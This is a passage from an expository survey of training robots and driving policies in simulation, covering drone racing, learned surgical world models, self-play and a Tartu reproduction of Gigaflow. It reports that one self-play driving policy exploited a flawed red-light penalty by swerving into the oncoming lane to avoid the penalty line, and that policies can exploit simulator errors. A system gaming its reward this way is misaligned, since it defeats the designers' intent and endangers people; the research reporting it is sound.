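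Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced simulation-trained drones against a five-time Swiss champion without further training on real flights. Alone on the track, the policy completed all 13 trials. Its best time was 16.065 seconds, and the champion's was 17.109. The policy completed all five one-on-one races, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average, often crashing as he tried to catch up. In four races with three drones against him, the drones completed 92% of the course on average and he completed 58%.

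The policy trained for 200 million steps in about 27 hours on one graphics processor. At the 50 steps a second it used in real flight, that many steps would take about 46 days of continuous flying. Motion capture with 42 cameras gave the policy the position and velocity of every drone, whereas the champion had only his video feed. The experiment is good evidence that flying skill transfers from simulation, but it did not test whether a policy can race against several opponents using its own camera.

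Transfer also depends on what the policy learns to do. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared policies rewarded for winning with policies rewarded for steady progress around the track. Those rewarded for winning transferred more reliably, even though both groups used the same simulator, randomization and drones.

### Why a drone is easier to simulate than a towel

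A drone in flight touches nothing solid, so the forces on it mostly change smoothly. A small error in the simulated thrust causes a small error in the drone's path, which the policy can correct within a fraction of a second. The simulator also needs only the total force of the air on the drone, so it can ignore most details of the airflow. Geles and colleagues needed a model of the airflow because their drones flew close enough to disturb one another. They represented the air beneath each propeller as a stream of particles. They call this a very coarse approximation, but it was good enough for racing.

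A walking robot touches the ground at only a few points, its feet, and can often correct a bad step with the next one. *Fifty Failures a Day* adds that the model of the ground doesn't need to be perfect if the robot's feet give under load.

Handling objects is harder because a small error in friction can change whether an object moves at all, not just how fast it moves. Suppose a box presses on a table with a force of 10 newtons and the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5. The box stays still until a sideways push exceeds 5 newtons. If the simulator uses μ = 0.48, an error of 4%, a push of 4.9 newtons moves the simulated box but not the real one.

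Simulation gets harder as the number of contacts grows. Each fingertip on a jar may be sticking, slipping, rolling or letting go, so five fingertips have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, each with different equations. Finding the exact combination usually takes too long, so simulators use approximations. MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research, lets solid objects sink slightly into each other and pushes them apart as if there were a stiff spring between them. A policy trained over millions of attempts may learn to rely on this softness and fail with a real jar.

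Soft materials are also hard to simulate. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid object, but even a coarse grid of 50 by 50 points for a towel needs 7,500. The towel can also fold and touch itself almost anywhere, and it behaves differently when damp. Living tissue is also soft, and it can tear. Liquids split, splash and merge, so a simulator cannot track a fixed set of surface points. Fast simulators simplify most where objects make contact, but touch depends on how a fingertip and an object deform there.

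Domain randomization helps when a simulator's equations are right but its parameter values are off. It is much less useful for a damp towel, because varying the friction in a poor cloth model won't make it bunch and cling like terry cloth. Accurate models of soft materials exist, but they are too slow to run millions of times. One response is to change the robot instead. *Fifty Failures a Day* describes a hand made by the robotics company 1X whose fingers yield on contact and measure the force, so the policy can react to real contact without predicting it.

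### Handling objects without real demonstrations

In June 2026, a robot arm handled real objects after training only on synthetic demonstrations. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used a motion-planning program to generate about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, randomizing the textures, lighting, camera positions and object placement. They trained the policy, which predicts future camera images along with the robot's actions, for about 72 hours on 40 high-end graphics processors.

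The policy trained on synthetic data succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts (35%) on a real robot. It succeeded in five of ten attempts each at lifting a banana and lifting a brick, but only two of ten each at opening a drawer and putting a strawberry into a bowl. A different kind of policy, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The synthetic-data policy also started from a model already trained on video, so the demonstrations were not its only source of information about how objects look and move.

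World Labs reports much more reliable behaviour. In July 2026 it said that robots trained in its simulations had worked for an hour without help on each of five tasks, including routing a power cord, plugging in cables and moving test tubes. If these runs are typical, they would show that a simulator fitted closely to one task works for some flexible objects. But the company does not report how many runs it attempted or their success rates.

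*Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots still lack usable real experience. Language models could learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot actions. DROID, a large robot dataset, contains 76,000 demonstrations but only 350 hours of activity. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't record the forces involved or which commands would make a robot do the same thing. Simulation can supply both, but this helps only if simulated objects respond as real ones would.

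Karcini and colleagues call for better ways to turn videos, human movements and simulated practice into robot actions and rewards, rather than just more recorded robot demonstrations. Real data seems most necessary where contact matters and engineers cannot measure the task in advance. A drone developer can model most of what matters with good equations and some recorded flights, but nobody yet has equally good equations for everything a hand might touch.

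### From a demonstration to daily use

If a warehouse uses a robot a thousand times a day, a 95% success rate means 50 failures a day, and someone has to sort out each one. That rate looks impressive in a laboratory, but according to *Fifty Failures a Day*, warehouses want 99.9%, or one failure a day.

Most published experiments are far too small to show reliability of this kind. If a robot succeeds ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If a robot picked up one pencil every 20 seconds for an hour without failing, it would make 180 attempts, and its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.7%.

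Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but they can establish reliability only if the simulator reproduces rare failures accurately. World Labs compared several policies, at different stages of training, on one task: passing a cube from one robot arm to the other. It tested each version in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, and found that the simulator ranked the versions correctly. This helps developers decide which version to try on a real robot, but a customer can't learn from a correct ranking how often the best version will fail.

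Companies therefore still learn a lot from deployment. A humanoid robot from the company Figure loaded sheet metal at a BMW factory for most of 2025, contributing to more than 30,000 cars by Figure's count. BMW called this a successful pilot but not yet a proven business case. Deployed robots also encounter problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a shipment of cardboard whose perforations make the sheets stick together. Engineers can then add the problem to the simulator as a test for later versions. They can reproduce the cardboard's shape to the millimetre, but they may not know whether the simulated sheets stick together the way the real ones do.

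## Simulators learned from recordings

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It can learn from things that a camera can record but nobody has good equations for, such as how a particular gallbladder stretches. An early example was Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 simulator of the video game Doom, which predicted a compact numerical summary of each scene. Many recent learned simulators for robots generate video instead.

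### Predicting the next frames

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned simulator for the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used in research. The simulator is NVIDIA's general-purpose video model, Cosmos, trained further on recordings that pair each camera frame with the movements of the robot's arms. A simulated run begins with one real frame. The policy receives it and chooses the next 12 movements, and the model generates the 12 frames that should follow, which is 1.2 seconds of video. The policy then receives the last of those frames and chooses 12 more movements, so it sees only generated images after the first frame.

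Most such models generate video by removing noise. During training, developers blend a real clip x with random noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε,

where t is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the clip towards the noise. To generate a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps, taking the current frame and the robot's movements into account.

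The main advantage is that nobody has to enter the stiffness of the tissue or the way light reflects off it, because the network learns both from the recordings. But the recordings must include the robot's movements. Surgical video is plentiful, but most of it lacks a record of how the instruments moved. Zbinden and colleagues used about 13 hours of video paired with movement records for suturing on a practice pad. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) pooled paired recordings from more than 50 institutions into the largest open collection for medical robots.

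### How errors build up

During ordinary training, the model predicts from real frames, but in use it predicts from frames it generated itself. If it blurs a needle in one set of frames, the next prediction starts from a blurred needle. The suturing runs lasted up to 750 or 1,000 movements, depending on the task, and a 750-movement run needed 63 predictions in a row. By the arithmetic of the simulation lemma, a 1% chance of a decisive error in each prediction would give a 47% chance of at least one during the run.

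*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors built up in its model's simulation of a four-stage task, in which a robot packs a phone into a box in about 70 seconds. When the model generated the whole run from the first frame, objects drifted or disappeared, and it increasingly overstated how often the robot completed the later stages. Its estimates were much more accurate when each stage started from a recorded frame.

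Developers can also train a model on its own output, so that it learns to continue from imperfect frames. Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026) did this for a faster surgical simulator in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*. They report that it reduced but did not eliminate the drift.

### Testing surgical policies in a learned simulator

If a simulator ranks policies correctly, developers can test most of them there and take only the best to a real robot. Zbinden and colleagues tested a simulator's rankings using three kinds of policy, each at two stages of training. Each of the six policies made ten real attempts at each of four tasks: picking up a needle, handing it from one arm to the other, passing it through the pad and tying a knot. The researchers then started simulated runs from the first frames of those attempts, repeated each run three times with different random noise, and had two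 people judge the videos.

The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a rising straight line, but the simulator overstated success by 14 percentage points on average. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had closed in the wrong place. The reverse error, a needle falling out of a good grasp, was less common.

Zbinden and colleagues also trained a version of their simulator without the failed attempts, and it overstated success by 32.5 points. Its rankings were only slightly worse, with an average ranking error of 0.15 instead of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like World Labs' simulator, it ranked policies fairly well but did not accurately predict how often they would really succeed.

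To avoid watching hundreds of videos, the team trained a classifier to judge them, and its judgments had a similar correlation with real results, at 0.76. The team also tested a policy for gallbladder surgery on pig tissue outside the body. The policy succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones, which is encouraging, but nine trials are too few to establish much.

The faster version by Gamazo Tejero and colleagues removes noise in two steps instead of 35, so a person or a policy can control it in real time. Across all tasks, its results had a correlation of 0.70 with real results. Within single tasks, the correlation was 0.77 for passing the needle through the pad, but −0.39 for handing it over and −0.24 for tying a knot, so on those last two the simulator tended to score worse policies higher. The overall figure hid this, probably because the simulator still reproduced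 which tasks were harder. It drew thread particularly badly where the thread crossed itself, as it must in a knot. It also understated success by 12 points on average, so developers cannot assume that every version errs in the same direction and subtract a fixed amount.

### Why recordings of experts hide failure

Experts rarely miss the needle when demonstrating a grasp, so in nearly every recording the gripper closes and holds it. A network can therefore predict the recordings well without learning what makes a grasp fail. If 2% of the recorded grasps fail, a model that always predicts success is correct for 98% of them. But if a half-trained policy misses half its grasps, the same model overstates the policy's success rate by 50 percentage points.

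The simulator overestimates weak policies the most because they make the most mistakes that experts don't make. *GroundedDream* (2026) found this pattern when it compared two learned simulators with a physics simulator, and *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. This bias also makes weak and strong policies harder to tell apart.

The most direct remedy is to record failures. *VLAW* (2026) runs the policy on a real robot and adds its successes and failures to the training data. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead collects failures in a physics simulator. These made up only 71 of its roughly 6,486 hours of training data, but they helped. For a policy with a true success rate of 10%, the line fitted to the results gives an estimate of 26% without the failures and 19% with them.

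Another approach doesn't need any recordings of failure. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, altered the movements in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper close at the wrong time. They had no video of the results, so they trained their model to generate videos that followed the altered movements and that another AI model rated as physically plausible. This can teach a simulator not to let a cup float or pass through a table, but it can't establish whether a particular cup would have slipped, because nobody tried the altered movement.

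These newer models agree with real robots more closely than Cosmos-Surg-dVRK did, though on different tasks. The model by Tu and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each judged on the same 90 sessions. They trained it on about 45,000 robot recordings, some of them simulated, and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects. However, the test cannot replace real runs because it needs the movements each policy made in them, and the policies never had to react to generated images. ProWorld's policies did react to generated images, and its correlation was 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. Like the Cosmos-Surg-dVRK figure, this one pools different tasks, so it may overstate how well the model distinguishes policies on any one task.

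A simulator can also estimate success rates fairly well but be wrong about why policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven learned simulators with a physics simulator. The learned simulator that best matched the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.60 for those rates, but only 0.35 for how often the policies failed in carrying out a movement. A developer would need to know about those failures to fix a policy.

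### Generating training data

A learned simulator can also generate demonstrations for a policy to copy. He, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cosmos-H-Surgical* with a robot that picks up a needle from a rubber pad and passes it to its other arm. They adapted a surgical video model using 5, 10 or 20 real demonstrations and generated up to 560 videos of the task. The videos didn't come with data on the robot's movements, so a second network inferred the movements from pairs of frames.

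Policies trained on both real and generated demonstrations predicted the human operator's movements in 40 other recordings more accurately than policies trained only on the real ones. Adding more generated videos improved the predictions. This is useful when real demonstrations are scarce. But He and colleagues did not report how often the robot picked up the needle, and a policy can match the operator's movements more closely on average and still miss the grasp.

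Zhou and colleagues did measure success, but in a physics simulator rather than the real world. They trained their model on 500 runs of a task in which a robot presses a bell, generated 512 more runs, and kept only the successful ones. After further training on 401 original and 480 generated successes, the policy's success rate rose from 71% to 91% on a fixed set of starting positions, but only from 73% to 77% on random ones. Some of the gain may have come from the original successes. The evidence for this use is weaker than the evidence for ranking, because neither experiment measured success on a real robot.

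### Practising inside the model

Reinforcement learning can make better use of a learned simulator because the policy learns from its failures as well as its successes. But the policy may also learn to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom policy did. The best-documented real-world gain comes from Zhou and colleagues. For each of six tasks, including precise insertion and handling soft objects, they trained a policy on 100 human demonstrations and recorded 120 of its attempts. They trained the simulator on those attempts, then had the policy practise only in the simulator. The average success rate on the real robot rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, or from about 47 to 67 successes in 120 trials.

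On the phone-packing task, successes rose from 6 to 15 out of 20 after the policy practised each stage separately, starting from recorded frames so that errors had less time to build up. After practising the whole task from the beginning, with a reward for each stage, it succeeded 11 times out of 20. With so few trials, the difference between the two ways of practising could be chance, but the rise from 6 to 15 probably isn't.

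Practice in the model was also not especially quick. One round of training took about two hours with full-length runs, compared with 28 minutes with short ones. The main benefit is needing fewer real attempts. In another test, a physics simulator stood in for the real world, and the task was to pick up a bottle and set it upright. The original policy succeeded in 79% of attempts. After practising directly, with only as many real attempts as the learned simulator had needed, it succeeded in 74%. After practising in the learned simulator, it succeeded in 93%, close to the 95% it reached with unlimited direct practice.

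Other projects report larger gains. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1% through reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned simulator, though the policy may not have practised inside that simulator. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) alternates between improving the policy in the simulator and updating the simulator with the new policy's runs. The updates matter because a better policy reaches situations that the old recordings don't cover. After two rounds, real-world success improved by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another.

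### Driving and rare events

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so it gives a policy few examples of situations in which something has started to go wrong. Tian, Li and colleagues (*SIMSCALE*, 2025) created such situations from about 100,000 recorded driving scenarios. They rebuilt each scene in three dimensions as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs fitted to the camera images and laser measurements. They could then move the car up to 2 metres sideways or 20 metres along the road and render what its cameras would have seen. The other cars reacted according to simple rules. The researchers then either used a program that knew every car's exact position to work out how to drive on safely, or found a human manoeuvre that would bring the car back. They trained the policy to copy the result.

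The images come from a reconstruction, not from earlier generated frames, so errors don't build up as they do in a video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another mixed design, OmniDreams, in which a video model generates the car's sensor data and a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

Adding simulated scenes, without any more real ones, improved driving scores by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult situations and 2.9 on a broader one that uses only real scenarios. Neither benchmark involved driving a real car. The larger gain needs some caution because the difficult benchmark includes 4,164 scenes rendered with the same technique as the added ones.

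The method adds near misses and recoveries but no crashes. Tian and colleagues removed every simulated run in which the car collided or left the road, because they wanted examples worth copying. A policy can learn how to return from the edge of its lane from the remaining runs, but not what happens when a tyre hits the kerb at speed.

### What the recordings leave out

A learned simulator lets a policy reuse recorded experience many times and try new combinations of movements, which can replace a lot of real practice. In the six robot tasks, 220 real runs per task were enough for a substantial gain. But the model has little data for predicting what happens in situations nobody has recorded. In surgery, these include many of the complications that make experience valuable, because surgeons try to prevent them and researchers cannot cause them in patients just to record them.

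Zbinden and colleagues tried their pig-tissue model on hand-made instrument movements unlike any in its training data. The model produced video of the tissue responding, but they had no real runs of those movements to compare the video with.

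## Self-play: skill without a teacher

A recording cannot show how other people would have reacted if a policy had done something different. In self-play, copies of the policy take the other people's parts and react to whatever the policy does. Nobody has to record or program the copies' behaviour.

In chess, one network can play both sides. It chooses White's move, and then the program turns the board round and swaps the colours so that the same network can choose Black's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this as

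π₂(a | s) = π₁(a | ψ(s)),

where s is the position, a is the move and ψ is the operation of swapping sides. After each game, training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The updated network then plays itself again.

The main advantage of self-play is that the opponent stays at a useful level. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whichever moves they try, so the results don't show which moves were better. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and p is the chance of winning, the variance of the results is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the players are equal, but only about 0.04 when one of them wins 99% of the games. A learner that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the same effect in simulated traffic, where the surrounding drivers improve along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without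 anyone designing harder tasks.

Self-play is much older than modern neural networks. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that improved by playing itself, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned in a similar way in the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without learning from any human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Before each move, AlphaZero searched ahead through continuations, using its network to decide which to explore. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual winner. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so the network could improve by learning to predict them.

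### Why it works in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average winnings when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if players can randomize among finitely many strategies,

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the second player can hold them to. Strategies that achieve these values form an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game the value is zero, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).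 A system can therefore prepare for human opponents without ever having met one.

This guarantee holds only if self-play reaches the equilibrium, which simple versions may not do. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that keeps learning to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never settles on the equilibrium of playing each a third of the time. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. More sophisticated algorithms, some of which average over past strategies, solve this problem for two-player zero-sum games.

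### When players have to coordinate

Suppose two cars meet on a road without markings. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely. Otherwise they crash. Let q be the share of other drivers who keep right, and p the probability that a learner does. The chance of a crash is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q).

The learner crashes less often if it favors the side of the road that other drivers use more often. When all the drivers are copies of the same learner, a small accidental majority grows until everyone keeps to one side. Another training run can settle on the other side. Each population avoids crashes on its own roads, but a car from one population would crash into every car it met in the other.

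Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents by self-play in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some populations learned to keep left and others to keep right. The researchers then trained new learners by self-play, adding a few observations of an existing population. Two observed actions from each of its ten agents were enough to steer the learners to that population's convention, although they were far too few for learning to drive by imitation.

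Such a small amount of data is enough because it only has to influence which convention self-play reaches. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the observations enlarge the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the existing convention. In the example of the two cars, the observations only need to push q past one half, and self-play then leads to the existing convention.

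More computation can't replace these observations, because both conventions earn the same reward. Bakhtin and colleagues say the same of cooperative games in general, and add that a system trained from scratch to communicate freely would almost certainly not arrive at English. The rule about which side of the road to use is easy to write down, but drivers also share expectations about how large a gap means another driver may merge, or who goes first when two cars arrive together. These expectations are closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group, and a population of AI copies is a different group from human drivers.

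### Gigaflow: driving without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a policy could learn to drive without human driving data. Its simulator, Gigaflow, used eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of lanes, which it randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored. It ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users with random starting points and destinations. A single network with six million parameters controlled all the road users, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

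The reward combined terms such as reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. Each road user had its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. Because the network could not see the other road users' weights or destinations, it had to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

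A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimated the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the full run. In a test where several lanes narrowed to one, the cars still crashed after 100 million steps of practice. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, they all merged reliably.

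Self-play doesn't always provide useful practice as the players improve, because they may also benefit from making things easier for each other. Unlike better chess opponents, who make the game harder, better drivers can make traffic easier. As the policy improved, most of its experience became orderly driving between junctions, from which it had little left to learn. The team therefore discarded up to 80% of the steps and kept those whose outcomes were noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted.

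Gigaflow's finished policy beat the previous best system on each of three driving benchmarks, although those systems were specialized and the policy had not trained on the benchmarks' data. On Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team reviewed them all and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, vehicles already overlapped at the start or a simulated driver swerved into the policy's car.

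Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. But every other road user in that test was a copy of the policy, set to put safety first, so the figure is weak evidence of how the policy would drive among people. The whole study took place in simulation, and the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of finding them in camera images.

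The benchmarks may also not have required self-play on this scale. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning without self-play and scored 93.1 on the nuPlan benchmark, close to Gigaflow's 93.8, with a thousandth as many steps. CaRL's simulator was slower, so the total computation was similar.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

Gigaflow's designers supplied many driving conventions through the reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine terms that had to be tuned individually. They ask whether a small amount of human driving data could teach these conventions instead. Their own reward was only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, so a policy could drive aggressively without penalty as long as it avoided both.

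They first trained a network by imitation on a small sample of human driving. This network, the anchor, stayed fixed while a second network learned by self-play. Training minimized

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[D_KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o))].

π_θ is the policy being trained, τ is the anchor, and o is what a driver observes. L_PPO is the loss from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it falls as the policy earns more reward. E averages over situations the policy itself gets into. The weight λ was 0.075, and setting it to zero gives ordinary self-play.

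The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) log[τ(a | o) / π(a | o)],

summed over the possible actions a. It is zero when the policy and the anchor give every action the same probability. Suppose that at some junction the anchor waits 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time. If the policy waits half the time, the divergence is 0.37, and after multiplying by λ the penalty is about 0.03. If the policy almost never waits, say 1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.29. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where this earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

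Both kinds of self-play used 20 billion steps. Each step represents a tenth of a second, so this is about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then put the policy in control of one car in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, with recorded human drivers around it, and measured how often it caused a collision:

| Human driving used | Imitation | Self-play |
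|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Increasing the human data from 30 minutes to 30 hours made no clear difference to self-play, whereas imitation kept improving. The anchor trained on 30 minutes reached its destination without an incident in only 37% of scenes, while the policy trained with its help did so in 97%. Self-play therefore provided nearly all the competence, and the human data influenced which of the many competent styles the policy adopted.

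Drivers trained with human data drove very differently from those trained by ordinary self-play. They took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38, and they kept longer distances and gave way more often. The collisions they caused were rarely severe, with 2% involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for ordinary self-play.

But with 30 minutes of human data, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6% without any. This cancelled out most of the benefit from fewer collisions, so the share of trips without any incident hardly changed (96.8%, compared with 96.7%). The case for using human data is therefore that it makes interactions with other drivers safer.

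### Recorded drivers and real starting scenes

The human drivers in this test were replayed recordings, so they could not react to the policy. If the policy waits where the original driver went ahead, the other cars still move as if it had gone ahead. The test therefore favours a policy that matches the original drivers' timing, which training on human data encourages.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested self-play on the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. Against recorded drivers, the policy caused collisions in 4.9% of runs when trained without human data and 2.6% when trained with 30 minutes of it. Against simple programmed drivers that could brake for the car ahead, the rates were 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes and 3.6% with three hours. The standard errors were about 0.4 points, so the benefit of human data against drivers that react is uncertain.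 A policy trained by imitation on 52 days of data caused collisions in 2.7% of runs against the recordings, about the same as the best self-play policies, but it completed far fewer trips.

The policy also depended on more real data than the 30 minutes suggests. It practised in up to 50,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, which supplied the road layout, every road user's starting position and the place each one had reached by the end. At nine seconds each, these scenes came from 125 hours of recorded traffic, although the policy did not see how people drove in them. With the 30-minute anchor and only ten practice scenes, it caused collisions in 14% of ordinary test scenes, compared with 0.7% after practising in 50,000. On the 200 difficult scenes, the rates were:

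| Practice scenes | No human driving | 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Having more scenes to practise in mattered much more than having human examples, at least up to 10,000 scenes. The 30 minutes of human driving were unusually varied, with 200 expert-driven clips from different scenes. Half an hour of one person's commute would probably have been less useful.

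Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same dependence on varied scenes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, policies trained on 10,000 or more scenes did as well in new scenes as in familiar ones, but still struggled with rare layouts such as roundabouts. When the researchers placed destinations behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of cars that arrived fell from 100% to 53.5%. Another 15 minutes of self-play in those scenes raised it back to 100%. This shows that a policy can quickly learn a missing manoeuvre once someone notices the gap, though 13 examples may not cover every kind of U-turn.

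### An attempt to reproduce Gigaflow in Tartu

In August 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen) reported much worse results than Gigaflow's. The researchers, who hope to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, trained two networks on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. One practised for the equivalent of 630 years and the other, a slower transformer design, for 57. They tested both in CARLA, a driving simulator whose score combines the share of a route completed with penalties for violations. The Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of routes where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99.

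This was not an exact replication. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had not trained on CARLA's maps, whereas Gigaflow had trained on variants of them. Sisask and colleagues also treated stop signs as give-way signs, so they did not penalize a car for failing to stop at one. Despite its low score, the transformer policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's, but it lost many points at red lights and stop signs.

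The researchers examined 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which was allowed in training but not in CARLA. In the other 16%, the policy exploited the way the training simulator penalized running a red light. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized a car for crossing it. The policy steered into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and drove through the red light without losing any reward.

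Self-play cannot correct this kind of mistake, because every copy of the agent receives the same faulty reward. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, even though its designers seem to have modelled the lights in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The policies also developed their own rules for giving way. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one encounter. Copies of the policy can coordinate without using the line, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

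Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. For example, a policy might pull out to pass a stopped car and meet one of CARLA's programmed cars coming the other way. Both would brake, but neither would make room. Training data suggests why cooperation matters so much. Nearly half of all collisions involved at least one driver with very little incentive to avoid them, and the other driver's caution made little difference. A policy that has practised mainly with cooperative copies of itself may not learn what to do when cooperation fails.

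### How much real data, and for what

In these experiments, policies learned to steer through traffic, merge and avoid collisions without copying anyone. Human examples were most useful for teaching policies to fit in with people. A small sample was enough for common habits, but it would not be enough for rare ones. For example, if a convention for making room for an ambulance comes up once in every 100 hours of driving, a random half-hour has about a 0.5% chance of including it.

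Designers can also describe human habits in the rewards instead of collecting examples. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations, using separate rewards for each. The rewards encouraged pedestrians to use pavements and crossings, and doubled a car's collision penalty if it hit a pedestrian. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, SHRED scored 0.721, worse than a leading imitation model (0.752) but slightly better than SPACeR (0.717), a self-play system by Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) that uses a large model of human driving as its anchor. Written rewards can replace examples only for habits that designers think to describe, and Chang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way rules missing from their rewards may not emerge.

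A real car also has to recognize what is around it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play drivers learned from lists of objects and their positions, and instead trains policies on simulated camera images. This brings back the sim-to-real gap, since real images contain glare, dirt and partly hidden pedestrians.

Plus, a company developing self-driving lorries, says it combines self-play with data from real driving (Plus, 2026). A separate safety layer checks the policy's proposed paths for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the lorry follows one. Such a layer could catch some mistakes that remain after self-play, but collision checks alone would not have stopped the Tartu policy from driving round its red lights, because it could do so without hitting anything.

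## Synthetic data and practice environments for computer work

Most computer work has no built-in result like a win in chess or a crash in a driving simulator, so developers who want a language model to practise it have to supply both the tasks and a way of marking the attempts. They usually automate both. A model writes tasks, such as short programming problems, and attempts each one several times. A verifier, such as a set of tests that runs the code, rejects the attempts that fail. The model then trains on the ones that pass, either by copying them or by reinforcement learning with a pass as the reward, and the cycle repeats.

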